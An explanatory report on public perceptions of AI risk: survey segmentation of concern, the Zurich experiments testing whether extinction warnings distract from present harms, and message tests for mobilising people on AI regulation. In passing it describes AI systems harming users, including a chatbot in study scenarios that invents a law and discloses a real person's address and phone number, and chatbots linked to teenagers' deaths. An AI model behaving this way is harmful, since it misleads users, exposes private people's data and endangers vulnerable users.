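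Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) did ask about malfunction in an earlier survey of 123 Americans, *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*. Respondents thought most risks unlikely except for unhelpful answers and misinformation. Li and colleagues' participants thought most of the failures and consequences likely, and the researchers attribute this to the concrete scenarios. The design may also have contributed because people who have to name something that could go wrong will presumably pick something plausible, and the failures in the long versions often came from real events.

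### Who people think should act

When asked who should deal with AI's potential harms, 48.9% of participants named governments and regulators and 46.7% named AI companies. Those who named companies often did so because, as one put it, "They built it." Participants could name several parties, and 29.5% described a joint effort. Only 11.6% named users, whom they expected to check answers and avoid relying on AI too much, and 7.1% named the general public. Few mentioned researchers or auditors.

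Experts also put companies well ahead of users. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible different parties were for addressing 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, while users and affected people were rated at most moderately responsible. The comparison is rough, because the experts rated how much responsibility each party bears, while an open question records who comes to mind. The public's answer also varies between studies. Li and colleagues cite a US survey by David and colleagues in which people assigned more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations.

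### Four groups behind one average

Each of these percentages describes a whole sample. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* instead divides the public into segments, based on 5,255 adults' answers to an August 2024 Pew survey. Six questions measured concern about bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job loss. Three others covered excitement or concern about AI, trust in it for important decisions, and regulation.

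Latent profile analysis finds such segments when nobody knows in advance who belongs together. Strictly, the paper uses latent class analysis, the version for answers that fall into categories. It works as follows:

1. The analyst assumes a number of hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer. Within a group, answers to different questions are assumed to be independent.
2. A computer starts with random guesses for the groups' sizes and answer probabilities, and works out how likely each person is to belong to each group.
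3. It uses these results to improve its guesses, and repeats the process until they settle. The researchers tried 500 random starts, because a single start can settle on a poor solution.
4. The analyst repeats this with different numbers of groups, chooses one, and names the groups after reading their typical answers.

Suppose 30% of people are "alarmed" and 70% are "calm". Alarmed people have an 80% chance of being extremely concerned about jobs and a 90% chance of being extremely concerned about privacy. For calm people, the chances are 10% and 20%. Alarmed people who answer "extremely concerned" to both questions then make up 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216 of all people, and calm people who do so make up 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.014. The chance that someone who gives both answers is alarmed is therefore 0.216/0.230, or about 94%.

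With the Pew data, adding groups kept improving the fit up to seven, the most the researchers tried. They chose four because the gains shrank after that and a fifth group would have included only 1.5% of people.

| Group | Share | Typical answer on the six dangers | Trust in AI for important decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned | 79% distrust it |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned | 68% distrust it |
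| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned | 46% distrust it, 35% unsure |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, with about half hardly or not at all concerned | 38% trust it, the most of any group |

If we score "somewhat" as 3, "very" as 4 and "extremely" as 5, and put the Ambivalent at about 2.5, the public's average is almost exactly 4, or "very concerned". But 57% of people belong to groups whose typical answer is different. A message written for the average person would be too mild for some of them and too strong for others.

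Averages can also hide differences by age that partly cancel out. Compared with people aged 30 to 49, those aged 65 and over were less likely to be in the Ambivalent or Extreme Alarm groups rather than the Pragmatist group. Age, sex, party and the other background characteristics together explained very little of which group people belonged to, so a communicator cannot guess someone's group from them.

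The paper concludes that people's differences can't be captured by a single scale from low to high concern. Its evidence for this is weak, because three of the four groups differ mainly in how strongly they answer. The assumption that answers are independent also failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. Some people may tick the same column for every question, which would produce groups much like these.

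The researchers formed the groups to study views of driving safety, and their advice covers only messages about self-driving cars. The Extreme Alarm group rated all six road hazards in the survey as most serious, which fits Douglas and Wildavsky's theory. But generally anxious people would produce the same pattern, and the analysis does not directly measure people's outlook on society.

Moderate Skeptics had the least favourable view of AI driving compared with human driving. This result does not fit a single scale of concern, because two other groups were more worried about AI. The paper attributes it to distrust, but those two groups also distrust AI more, so the result remains unexplained. The researchers tested no messages and asked nothing about extinction, so the four groups cannot show who would respond to an extinction warning.

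### Supplying the missing picture

The mental models approach implies that a message about a danger missing from someone's understanding of AI must first explain who does what and how that leads to harm. Li and colleagues' own summary seems to count against this, because they report that participants tended to name the same consequences whether or not they had read how Waso failed. This holds for familiar kinds of trouble. In a scenario about a fence dispute, for example, 14 people foresaw legal trouble after reading the short version and 17 after reading the long one, in which Waso invents a law.

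It does not hold for four scenarios about personal data and stereotypes. In one of them, the short version says only that a bored user asks Waso for fun places to visit, and its readers mostly foresaw wasted time. The long version adds that Waso replied with a real person's name, address and phone number, and 10 of its readers mentioned the disclosure of private information. Across the four scenarios, 29 of about 80 readers of the long versions named the data or stereotyping problem, compared with at most 16 of about 80 readers of the short ones. Choosing these four after seeing the results exaggerates the difference, and privacy is an easy problem to name after reading about a leaked phone number. Still, a one-sentence description was enough to make some readers mention a danger that few had thought of without it.

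It is less clear whether this new understanding lasts. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested risk reminders that appear while people use a chatbot. The reminders had a clearer effect on how participants scrutinized individual answers than on how much they trusted chatbots overall.

The Pew answers suggest that people don't need such a picture to say they are worried. When the survey named the six dangers, including the misuse of personal information, nearly 90% of adults fell into groups whose typical answer was at least "somewhat concerned" about each one. Explaining a danger is probably more useful for helping people recognize it or judge a remedy than for making more people say they are concerned. For data misuse, communicators can describe something that has already happened to a chatbot user. They have no such incident for extinction, and neither study tested whether an imagined one would work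 as well.

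## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms? The Zurich headline experiments

Since 2023, critics have argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim on 10,800 people and found little support for it. However, they measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, and many critics were at least as worried about distracting regulators, journalists and funders as about distracting the public.

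### The critics' case

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes its main charges. The editors compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that drew attention away from the real issues. They also thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

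Alex Hanna, a sociologist of AI labour, and the linguist Emily Bender are harsher in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argue that the real dangers include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse AI companies of publishing pseudoscientific research that points regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

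In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that harms people could already reduce should come before extinction risk if runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance nobody could foresee. They thought most of the statement's signatories believed this, and they did not dismiss the extinction risk. They added that the rules industry leaders were proposing against rogue AI would cement those leaders' own power. Only the argument about timing weakens as AI becomes more capable.

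Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turned such complaints into a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from real harms. None of the four effects is a change in how much ordinary people worry about bias or fraud, so an experiment on individual opinion can test only part of what the critics meant.

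### Price's reply: a big bang needs a low bar

Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, objected that *Nature* had ignored a basic rule of risk management. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they treat many patients for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

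For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough safety standard, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Even a one-in-10-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths (8 billion ÷ 10 million). At 5%, the median estimate in a survey of machine learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the figure would be 400 million. Price concludes that the burden of proof falls more heavily on people who want to set the extinction risk aside. They need to be extremely confident that it is negligible, and Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise for that.

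One objection is that the rule would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh its tiny probability. Price agrees that this is a reasonable worry in general, but replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

This is a good argument against ignoring extinction, but it does not refute the distraction hypothesis. An editor could accept the rule and still object that a parliamentary hearing on extinction replaces one on fraud. Price grants that time and money are finite, and recommends that people working on short-term risks collaborate with those working on long-term risks. Neither Price nor *Nature* tried to measure whether attention to one danger reduces attention to the other.

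### How the experiments worked

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online survey experiments from 2024. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited participants through Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice.

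| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US |

Each study randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

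Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. The article concentrates on three ratings:

- *Capability*: how likely AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- *Likelihood*: how likely the outcome was within the next ten years.
- *Impact*: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked about capability. They then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 they asked about those two separately. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

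### Present harms rated higher

In Study 3, every group rated present harms well above existential risks on both capability and likelihood, including the group that had just read about catastrophe. The autumn 2026 polls fit this pattern, since extinction came last among the five risks in the ABC News report.

Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are "much more worried" about present risks. The three ratings only partly support this, because none measures worry, and people can worry most about something they think unlikely.

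Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, and even about the same as that of AI's benefits. Many people probably gave high marks to anything important, which left no room on the ten-point scale for something far worse. If so, the similar ratings don't mean that people think a threat to all of humanity matters no more than biased software, and the scale cannot measure how much worse they think a catastrophe would be.

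### What the catastrophe headlines changed

Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point while the rest stay the same. Study 3 also used a ten-point scale, on which the estimated rise was 0.31, but the evidence for that rise was weak.

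The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines should lower the ratings of present harms. The estimates were as follows:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
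| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

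Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, although only the first is clearly different from zero. The one negative estimate, a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, just misses the significance threshold. It is also the form of distraction one would most expect, because people who have just read about the end of humanity may still think biased hiring software is common but find it less serious by comparison.

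Study 3 did not reproduce the drop. Its P value before adjustment (0.45) implies a standard error of about 0.15, so its true effect probably lies between −0.2 and +0.4, a range that excludes Study 2's estimate of −0.42. The two estimates are about two and a half standard errors apart. A gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times, so differences in design may have mattered. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while Study 3's participants were all American and rated every statement. A simple average of the two estimates is a drop of about 0.15 points out of ten, with a plausible range from −0.36 to +0.05.

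Hoes and Gilardi report in their results that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is fair. The article's title is a little too strong, since extinction warnings could still have a small effect on how serious people think present harms are, though a large effect looks unlikely.

### Why worries might add up

The critics' argument assumes that people have a fixed amount of concern to divide among AI's dangers. A rating scale lets people rate every danger highly, and there are reasons to think that they can also worry more about one danger without worrying less about the others.

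One possible explanation is that a warning about extinction is also a claim that AI is powerful. A reader who comes to believe that AI could escape human control has more reason to believe that it could do an accountant's job. This would explain why, in Study 1, catastrophe headlines raised the capability rating for present harms nearly two-thirds as much as they raised the rating for catastrophe. If so, fear of job loss should rise, while concern about invented court cases or faulty fraud detection should rise less or even fall, because those harms come from AI working badly. The article groups present harms together, so it does not test this.

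A warning may also change what people think of AI companies. Someone who hears that a firm may be unable to control the system it is building could reasonably doubt that the firm is careful with personal data.

Three of the four segments in the Pew data, described in the previous section, differed mainly in how strongly people answered about every danger, which is consistent with worries that rise together. But in Hoes and Gilardi's factor analysis, a check on which answers tend to go together, ratings of existential and present risks formed two separate clusters. People do not seem to have a single general worry about AI that any alarming headline increases. This may be why the effect on views of present harms was smaller and less reliable than on views of catastrophe.

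Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article for *Time*, that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Some sceptics about superintelligence agree. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, proposes that work on present concerns, such as military misuse, would also counter longer-term existential risks. For example, an independent audit before a model's release could check whether the model discriminates and whether it helps people make weapons.

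Other measures help with only one kind of danger. Swoboda and colleagues, who on the whole reject the distraction argument, concede that removing bias and toxic language from training data might do nothing about existential risk. Auditors also have limited time, so testing for one kind of danger leaves them less time to test for the other.

### What one dose of headlines cannot show

The experiments measured responses soon after a single exposure, so they do not show the effect of reading such headlines every week for a year. By 2024 most participants had probably already seen extinction warnings, so the control group was not really unexposed. The reported tests cover only whether extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms, and do not establish that headlines about present harms leave concern about extinction intact. They also do not measure action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues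 (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction messages have not produced sustained mobilisation.

A deeper problem is that the questionnaire reminded people of present harms. Someone who had just read five headlines about catastrophe might not have thought of biased software again that day, but when asked about it, they rated the risk as highly as before. The experiment therefore measured how people judge present harms when asked about them, while much of the critics' complaint is about whether these harms come to mind at all. Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

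Gilardi and four co-authors had already warned in October 2024, according to the Hertie School, that dominant narratives about generative AI can skew policy agendas and research priorities. Newspapers have limited pages, legislatures limited hours and funders limited budgets, so competition between extinction warnings and present harms is more plausible in these institutions than in a person's answers to a questionnaire.

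### Newspapers, legislatures and research

The evidence on institutions is patchy and entirely observational. *Nature*'s complaint assumes that newspapers have a fixed amount of space for AI, but *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several studies that found a sharp increase in news coverage of AI. When total coverage grows, articles about extinction can increase without displacing articles about bias, although both may displace articles on other subjects. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that right-leaning American outlets gave particular attention to mass harm and extinction when they covered AI's dangerous capabilities. Yet these outlets covered misinformation in about the same share of their articles (20.8%) as left-leaning outlets did (21.6%).

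Extinction warnings do not seem to have distracted American state governments from present harms. If anything, their AI committees neglected catastrophic risks. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61% of the reports and misinformation in 44%. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, which 48% of the research papers in their comparison mentioned.

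The reports did not cover present harms very thoroughly either. They discussed benefits in more depth than risks in every sector the researchers compared, and they named no risks at all for farming. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found something similar in six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Witnesses and senators repeatedly said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that America had to build it in its own way and stay ahead. Leach concludes that the promised benefits, such as curing cancer, drew attention away from current harms. On this account, hope was the main distraction, more than fear of extinction. Leach looked for recurring themes in the transcripts but did not measure how long each subject was discussed, so the study cannot show how much discussion of current harms was displaced by either hope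 or fear.

Existential risk has attracted political attention and money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which casts doubt on a central argument for the risk, cites the British summit of 2023, more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, a California bill aimed largely at catastrophic risks. But California's governor vetoed that bill and signed several others on deepfakes and similar problems. Swoboda and colleagues cite these decisions, along with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job displacement, as evidence that politicians had not forgotten present harms. One of those colleagues, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not a neutral party. Narayanan had no such reason to agree, but he has since said publicly that he was wrong about distraction. He also said that since the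 executive order, campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to cooperate.

The best figures are counts of research papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers accepted at academic conferences and similar venues. Papers on AI safety rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Papers on AI ethics, the field that covers most present harms, nearly quadrupled from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. Safety therefore gained its share mostly from subjects other than ethics.

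The same data can support a more pessimistic reading. The number of race-focused ethics papers grew from 17 to 69, but their share of ethics research did not increase, and they remained rare at the machine learning conferences where most safety work appears. Ethics might have grown faster without the boom in safety. "Safety" also covers much more than extinction, including work on making today's chatbots refuse dangerous requests.

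### A study that could settle it

Researchers would need to change how much an institution hears about extinction to detect competition, then measure how it divides a limited resource. For example, they could randomly send half of a large group of state legislators a briefing on extinction risk and the other half an equally long briefing on road repair. Over the next year, they would count the bills and hearing hours each group gave to AI fraud, AI bias, extinction and subjects unrelated to AI. The critics would be right about legislatures if the extinction group spent less time on fraud and bias than the road repair group, and wrong if its extra hours on extinction came out of the unrelated subjects instead. Legislators talk to one another, which would blur the comparison, so it might be better to assign whole committees.

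Researchers can't randomise what a national newspaper prints, but they could compare coverage of present harms just before and after a sudden, prominent extinction warning. They would have to choose warnings that did not coincide with the release of a striking new model, because such releases lead journalists to write more about every aspect of AI. A similar study of grants would need several years of data, because funding decisions lag behind changes in mood.

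No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done any of this. The September 2026 overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* takes Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals from present harms, but lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

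## Jobs and children against extinction: a message test on 1,063 Americans

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues argued that campaigners for stricter AI rules should talk about jobs and children first, because warnings of extinction do not get the public to act. In the team's main test, 1,063 Americans chose between 18 short messages, and those about extinction did worst. A British trial in 2026 had a similar result. There is much less evidence for their other claim, that public pressure over jobs and children could produce rules that also protect against catastrophe.

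The paper is a joint project of the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to make the public care about AI; the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank; and the campaign agency Blue State. The dispute is about tactics, since Trippenbach and colleagues take catastrophic risk seriously and want governments to reduce it. But they doubt that politicians will defy a wealthy industry over an issue that few voters rank highly.

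### AI's low salience in 2025

In 2025, most people told pollsters they were worried about AI, but it ranked low on lists of public priorities. The team also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when AI scientists and company heads signed their one-sentence statement. Britain's AI summit that November had little effect on these searches. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news reports of deaths linked to chatbots, including those of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California.

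In August 2025, when Raine's death was in the news, searches for "AI extinction" also rose. The team treats this rise as a by-product of the suicide story. It also mildly supports their strategy, since some people who looked up a narrow harm may have gone on to look up extinction. But the team concedes that search counts are volatile, and people who search for a topic may not go on to join a campaign.

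AI has probably moved up the list since then. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third of more than 18,000 people surveyed in 15 countries put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security. At about the same time, only 6% of American voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues. The two figures may not conflict, because people asked about the next five years are more likely to choose AI over problems they already have, such as rent.

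### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail to mobilise people:

- *Avoidance of death.* According to terror management theory, people defend themselves against thoughts of their own death. A message that everyone may die gives them a reason to stop listening.
- *Poor grasp of exponential growth.* People tend to expect change to continue in a straight line. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every six months. After three years, the system can do 64-hour tasks. Someone who saw the first doubling and expected one more hour every six months would predict seven-hour tasks, and would find a warning based on the true figure absurd.
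- *Lack of personal reference.* People remember information better when they can connect it to themselves. Most people have had a job or know a child, but nobody has lived through anything like human extinction.

Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, because they too threatened everyone, yet large movements formed against them. The team replies that people who remembered the Second World War built the movement of the 1950s and 1960s, and that such memories were still common in 1983. This can only be part of the answer, because a 20-year-old who marched in 1983 was born 18 years after the war ended.

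The team admits that it inferred these barriers from research in other fields and has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. People might also ignore extinction warnings because they don't believe them. American voters may have thought existential risks from AI unlikely, but Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues found in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) that voters thought them more likely than experts did.

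### How maximum difference scaling works

When people rate messages one at a time, they can give all of them high marks. Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, prevents this by making them choose. The test worked as follows:

1. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.
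2. A computer picked four of the messages at random. The respondent chose the most compelling and the least compelling of the four.
3. Each respondent did this 15 times. That makes 15 × 4 = 60 showings, so a person saw each message about 60/18 = 3.3 times and each theme about ten times.
4. The researchers converted the choices into a score for each message and averaged the scores by theme.

A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as least compelling from the number of times they chose it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times they saw it. Suppose one person answers ten questions about the same four messages:

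| Invented message | Shown | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 10 | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1)/10 = +0.4 |
| Extinction | 10 | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5)/10 = −0.4 |
| A bland message | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A divisive message | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so these scores always average zero. Some message has to score below average, even if all four would move people to protest. The bland and divisive messages also get the same score, although a campaigner might have a good use for the divisive one and none for the bland one.

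The method ranks the messages precisely. With 1,063 respondents, each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people chose at random, a message's score would typically differ from zero by √(0.5/3,500), or about 0.012. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because answers from the same person resemble each other, but chance is unlikely to explain any sizeable gap between scores in the whole sample.

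### What people chose

The survey ran on 20 and 21 October 2025 with respondents from five online panels, and the team weighted their answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second, while messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents chose messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as least compelling more often than as most compelling, and extinction ranked last.

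| Group | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | Extinction ranked fourth of six |
| Aged 25–34 | Strong response to inequality |
| Aged 35–44 | More attention to mental health |
| Aged 65 and over | Strongest response to jobs and children |
| Women | Stronger response to children |
| People without children | Children ranked second |
| Trump voters | Stronger response to weapons of mass destruction |

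Extinction was the worst or second-worst performing theme in most groups, but it ranked fourth among the youngest adults. The description in the paper's abstract, "the lowest-performing theme across all demographics", is therefore an overstatement. Probably only a little over a hundred respondents were under 25, so extinction could easily rank third or fifth among them in another sample.

The theme of weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, scored higher than inequality and mental health, which are problems people already have. The results therefore also do not fit a simple contrast between distant catastrophes and present harms. The team suggests that world events had raised the theme's scores. It may also have scored well because people can picture an attack with such a weapon more easily than they can picture a superintelligence taking control, and because they know what governments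 do to prevent one.

People also don't seem to avoid every message that brings death to mind. Messages about weapons of mass destruction do so, and in focus groups on children's safety, participants repeatedly brought up the deaths of Setzer and Raine. The third barrier, a lack of personal reference, fits the results better if personal reference includes other people. Many of the over-65s who responded strongly to the message about jobs must have been retired, and people without children still ranked the message about children second. These respondents may have been thinking of a grandchild, a niece or a former colleague.

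### Why jobs may win the vote and lose the campaign

In a Seismic survey well before the message test, 57% of people worried about AI's effect on employment and 60% about its effect on relationships. Focus group participants talked about respect and being replaceable as well as pay. American unemployment was only 4.2% at the time.

But they rarely saw the risk to their own jobs as a political issue. Many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or to protect their position. This is a problem for the paper's recommendation, because a very compelling message about jobs may lead people to retrain without leading them to put pressure on politicians. Children may be the better theme for a campaign, even though they came second, because both parties' voters care about their safety and few people think children should have to deal with manipulative chatbots alone. In the earlier survey,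 69% of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI, and Seismic collected that figure before Raine's death became news.

### Can three sentences represent a theme?

The team concludes that a message's theme matters more than its tactic, such as telling a story or saying that many people agree. The mental health results cast some doubt on this. One of that theme's three messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled the whole theme below zero, while the other two averaged about zero. With a different third message, mental health might have finished in the middle. Extinction also had only three messages, and better-written ones might have scored higher.

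The messages about children had the most consistent scores, which makes that result safer to rely on. The best support for the extinction result comes from other tests, which used different wordings and also found such messages weak. The team calls for more testing, with more messages and with images.

Other message tests show that wording can matter a lot. In summer 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people show their reactions while they listen to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that "AI is making people dumber" did poorly because people who used AI did not think it was making *them* dumber. "AI is dehumanizing" did much better, especially with liberals. A researcher could easily have filed both claims under mental health, even though they are different.

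Message tests measure persuasion, so a message can also win one without being true. The polling firm Blue Rose Research showed people an advertisement that said, "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of our jobs," and measured how far it moved voters towards Democrats. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from a Washington technology think tank, objects that the figure has no credible basis and is far from mainstream estimates. A campaign that used whichever jobs message scored highest could misinform people about a real danger.

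### Twenty groups in five countries

Trippenbach and colleagues do not expect to mobilise everyone, so they looked for the most likely recruits. They used the survey behind Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which covered more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe in June 2025. Respondents placed themselves on 15 sliders, each running between two opposed statements about AI or the world in general.

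The analysts first used principal component analysis, which combines answers that tend to go together into uncorrelated scores. Without this step, if a survey had ten questions about civic engagement and two about the economy, the groups would mainly reflect civic engagement. The analysts then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which works like the latent class analysis of the Pew data but uses continuous scores instead of categorical answers. It treats the population as overlapping clusters, each with its own centre, size and shape. The analysts assigned each person to their most probable cluster.

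The team chose the number of clouds using the Bayesian information criterion, k ln(n) − 2 ln(L), where n is the number of people, L measures how well the model fits their answers, and k is the number of quantities the model estimates. Lower values are better, so an extra cloud has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the increase in k. On this basis, the team settled on 20 segments. With about 10,000 respondents, the average segment has about 500 people, or 100 per country.

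The team picked out five segments as close to civic action and would target two of them first:

- *Tech-Positive Urbanites* number about 20.2 million across the five countries. They tend to be educated, follow the news closely and protest more than most people. They use AI a great deal and might trust it to manage their money. They are also twice as likely as average to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.
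- *World Guardians* number about 31.2 million. They are generally affluent, slightly older and socially progressive, and they often vote and sign petitions. Few feel that their own jobs are at risk, but they worry about future generations, and 57% are concerned about AI decisions in warfare. They are the segment most likely to say there is too little regulation of AI (60%).

These descriptions make it less obvious that jobs and children are the right messages. The October test reported results by age, sex, parenthood and vote, so it does not show what Urbanites or World Guardians found compelling. Urbanites would probably respond to a message about jobs. World Guardians might prefer one about war or climate. Because they already worry about existential risk, an extinction message that fails with the average American could do better with them.

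The choice of segments also fits poorly with the team's view that many people see AI as one more part of a system that already works against them, and that poorer people feel this most. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) similarly concludes that American voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat. But one of the two target segments is affluent, and the other mostly has mid-level white-collar jobs. People with the strongest grievances may be easy to convince but hard to recruit, because they trust institutions less and may expect nothing from a petition.

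### From a preferred message to action

The MaxDiff test had no control group, and nobody in it signed or joined anything. Suppose the jobs message would persuade 6 in 100 people to sign a petition, the children message 5, and the extinction message either 4 or 0. People could rank the three messages the same way in both cases, but campaigning on extinction would be a serious mistake only if the figure were 0.

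Averages also matter less to a movement than to a candidate. A message that didn't move 98% of American adults but turned 2% into committed campaigners would finish last in most tests, yet it would recruit about five million people. There is no evidence that a one-sentence extinction message does this, but the reported scores don't rule it out. The length of the message may matter too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience's median estimate of extinction risk rose from 50% to 70% at a Harvard book talk, where they heard the argument for that risk at length.

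Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a test that comes closer to measuring action. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a plan to show people texts about different harms, then record their intentions and real acts such as signing a petition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports the results of the preregistered trial, run in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

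The British trial is better evidence than the American ranking because it was randomised. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that a short text about extinction moves the average person less than most alternatives. Their results are less consistent on what should replace it. The environment came first in Britain but was not among Seismic's six themes, so jobs may have come first in America only because Seismic did not test a message about data centres. The modest British score for jobs is also consistent with the view of some focus group participants that losing a job is a private problem.

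More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure covers the whole sample, so it does not show whether people who read about the environment signed more often than those who read about extinction. Anger was the only emotion in the trial that predicted action. Some of that anger existed before people read the messages, so this is a correlation, and making a message angrier may not make it more effective.

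Some professionals doubt that such tests predict much. In the Cross Tabs interview *Say What You're For, with Anat Shenker-Osorio* (2025), Shenker-Osorio, a strategist who writes messages for progressive campaigns, criticises both MaxDiff and randomised trials because people do not encounter campaigns that way. Survey participants are paid to read every message, but in real life people scroll past most messages and hear the rest from a friend or an opponent. Social Change Lab's own proposal listed the possibility that messages that work in a survey would not mobilise anyone outside it.

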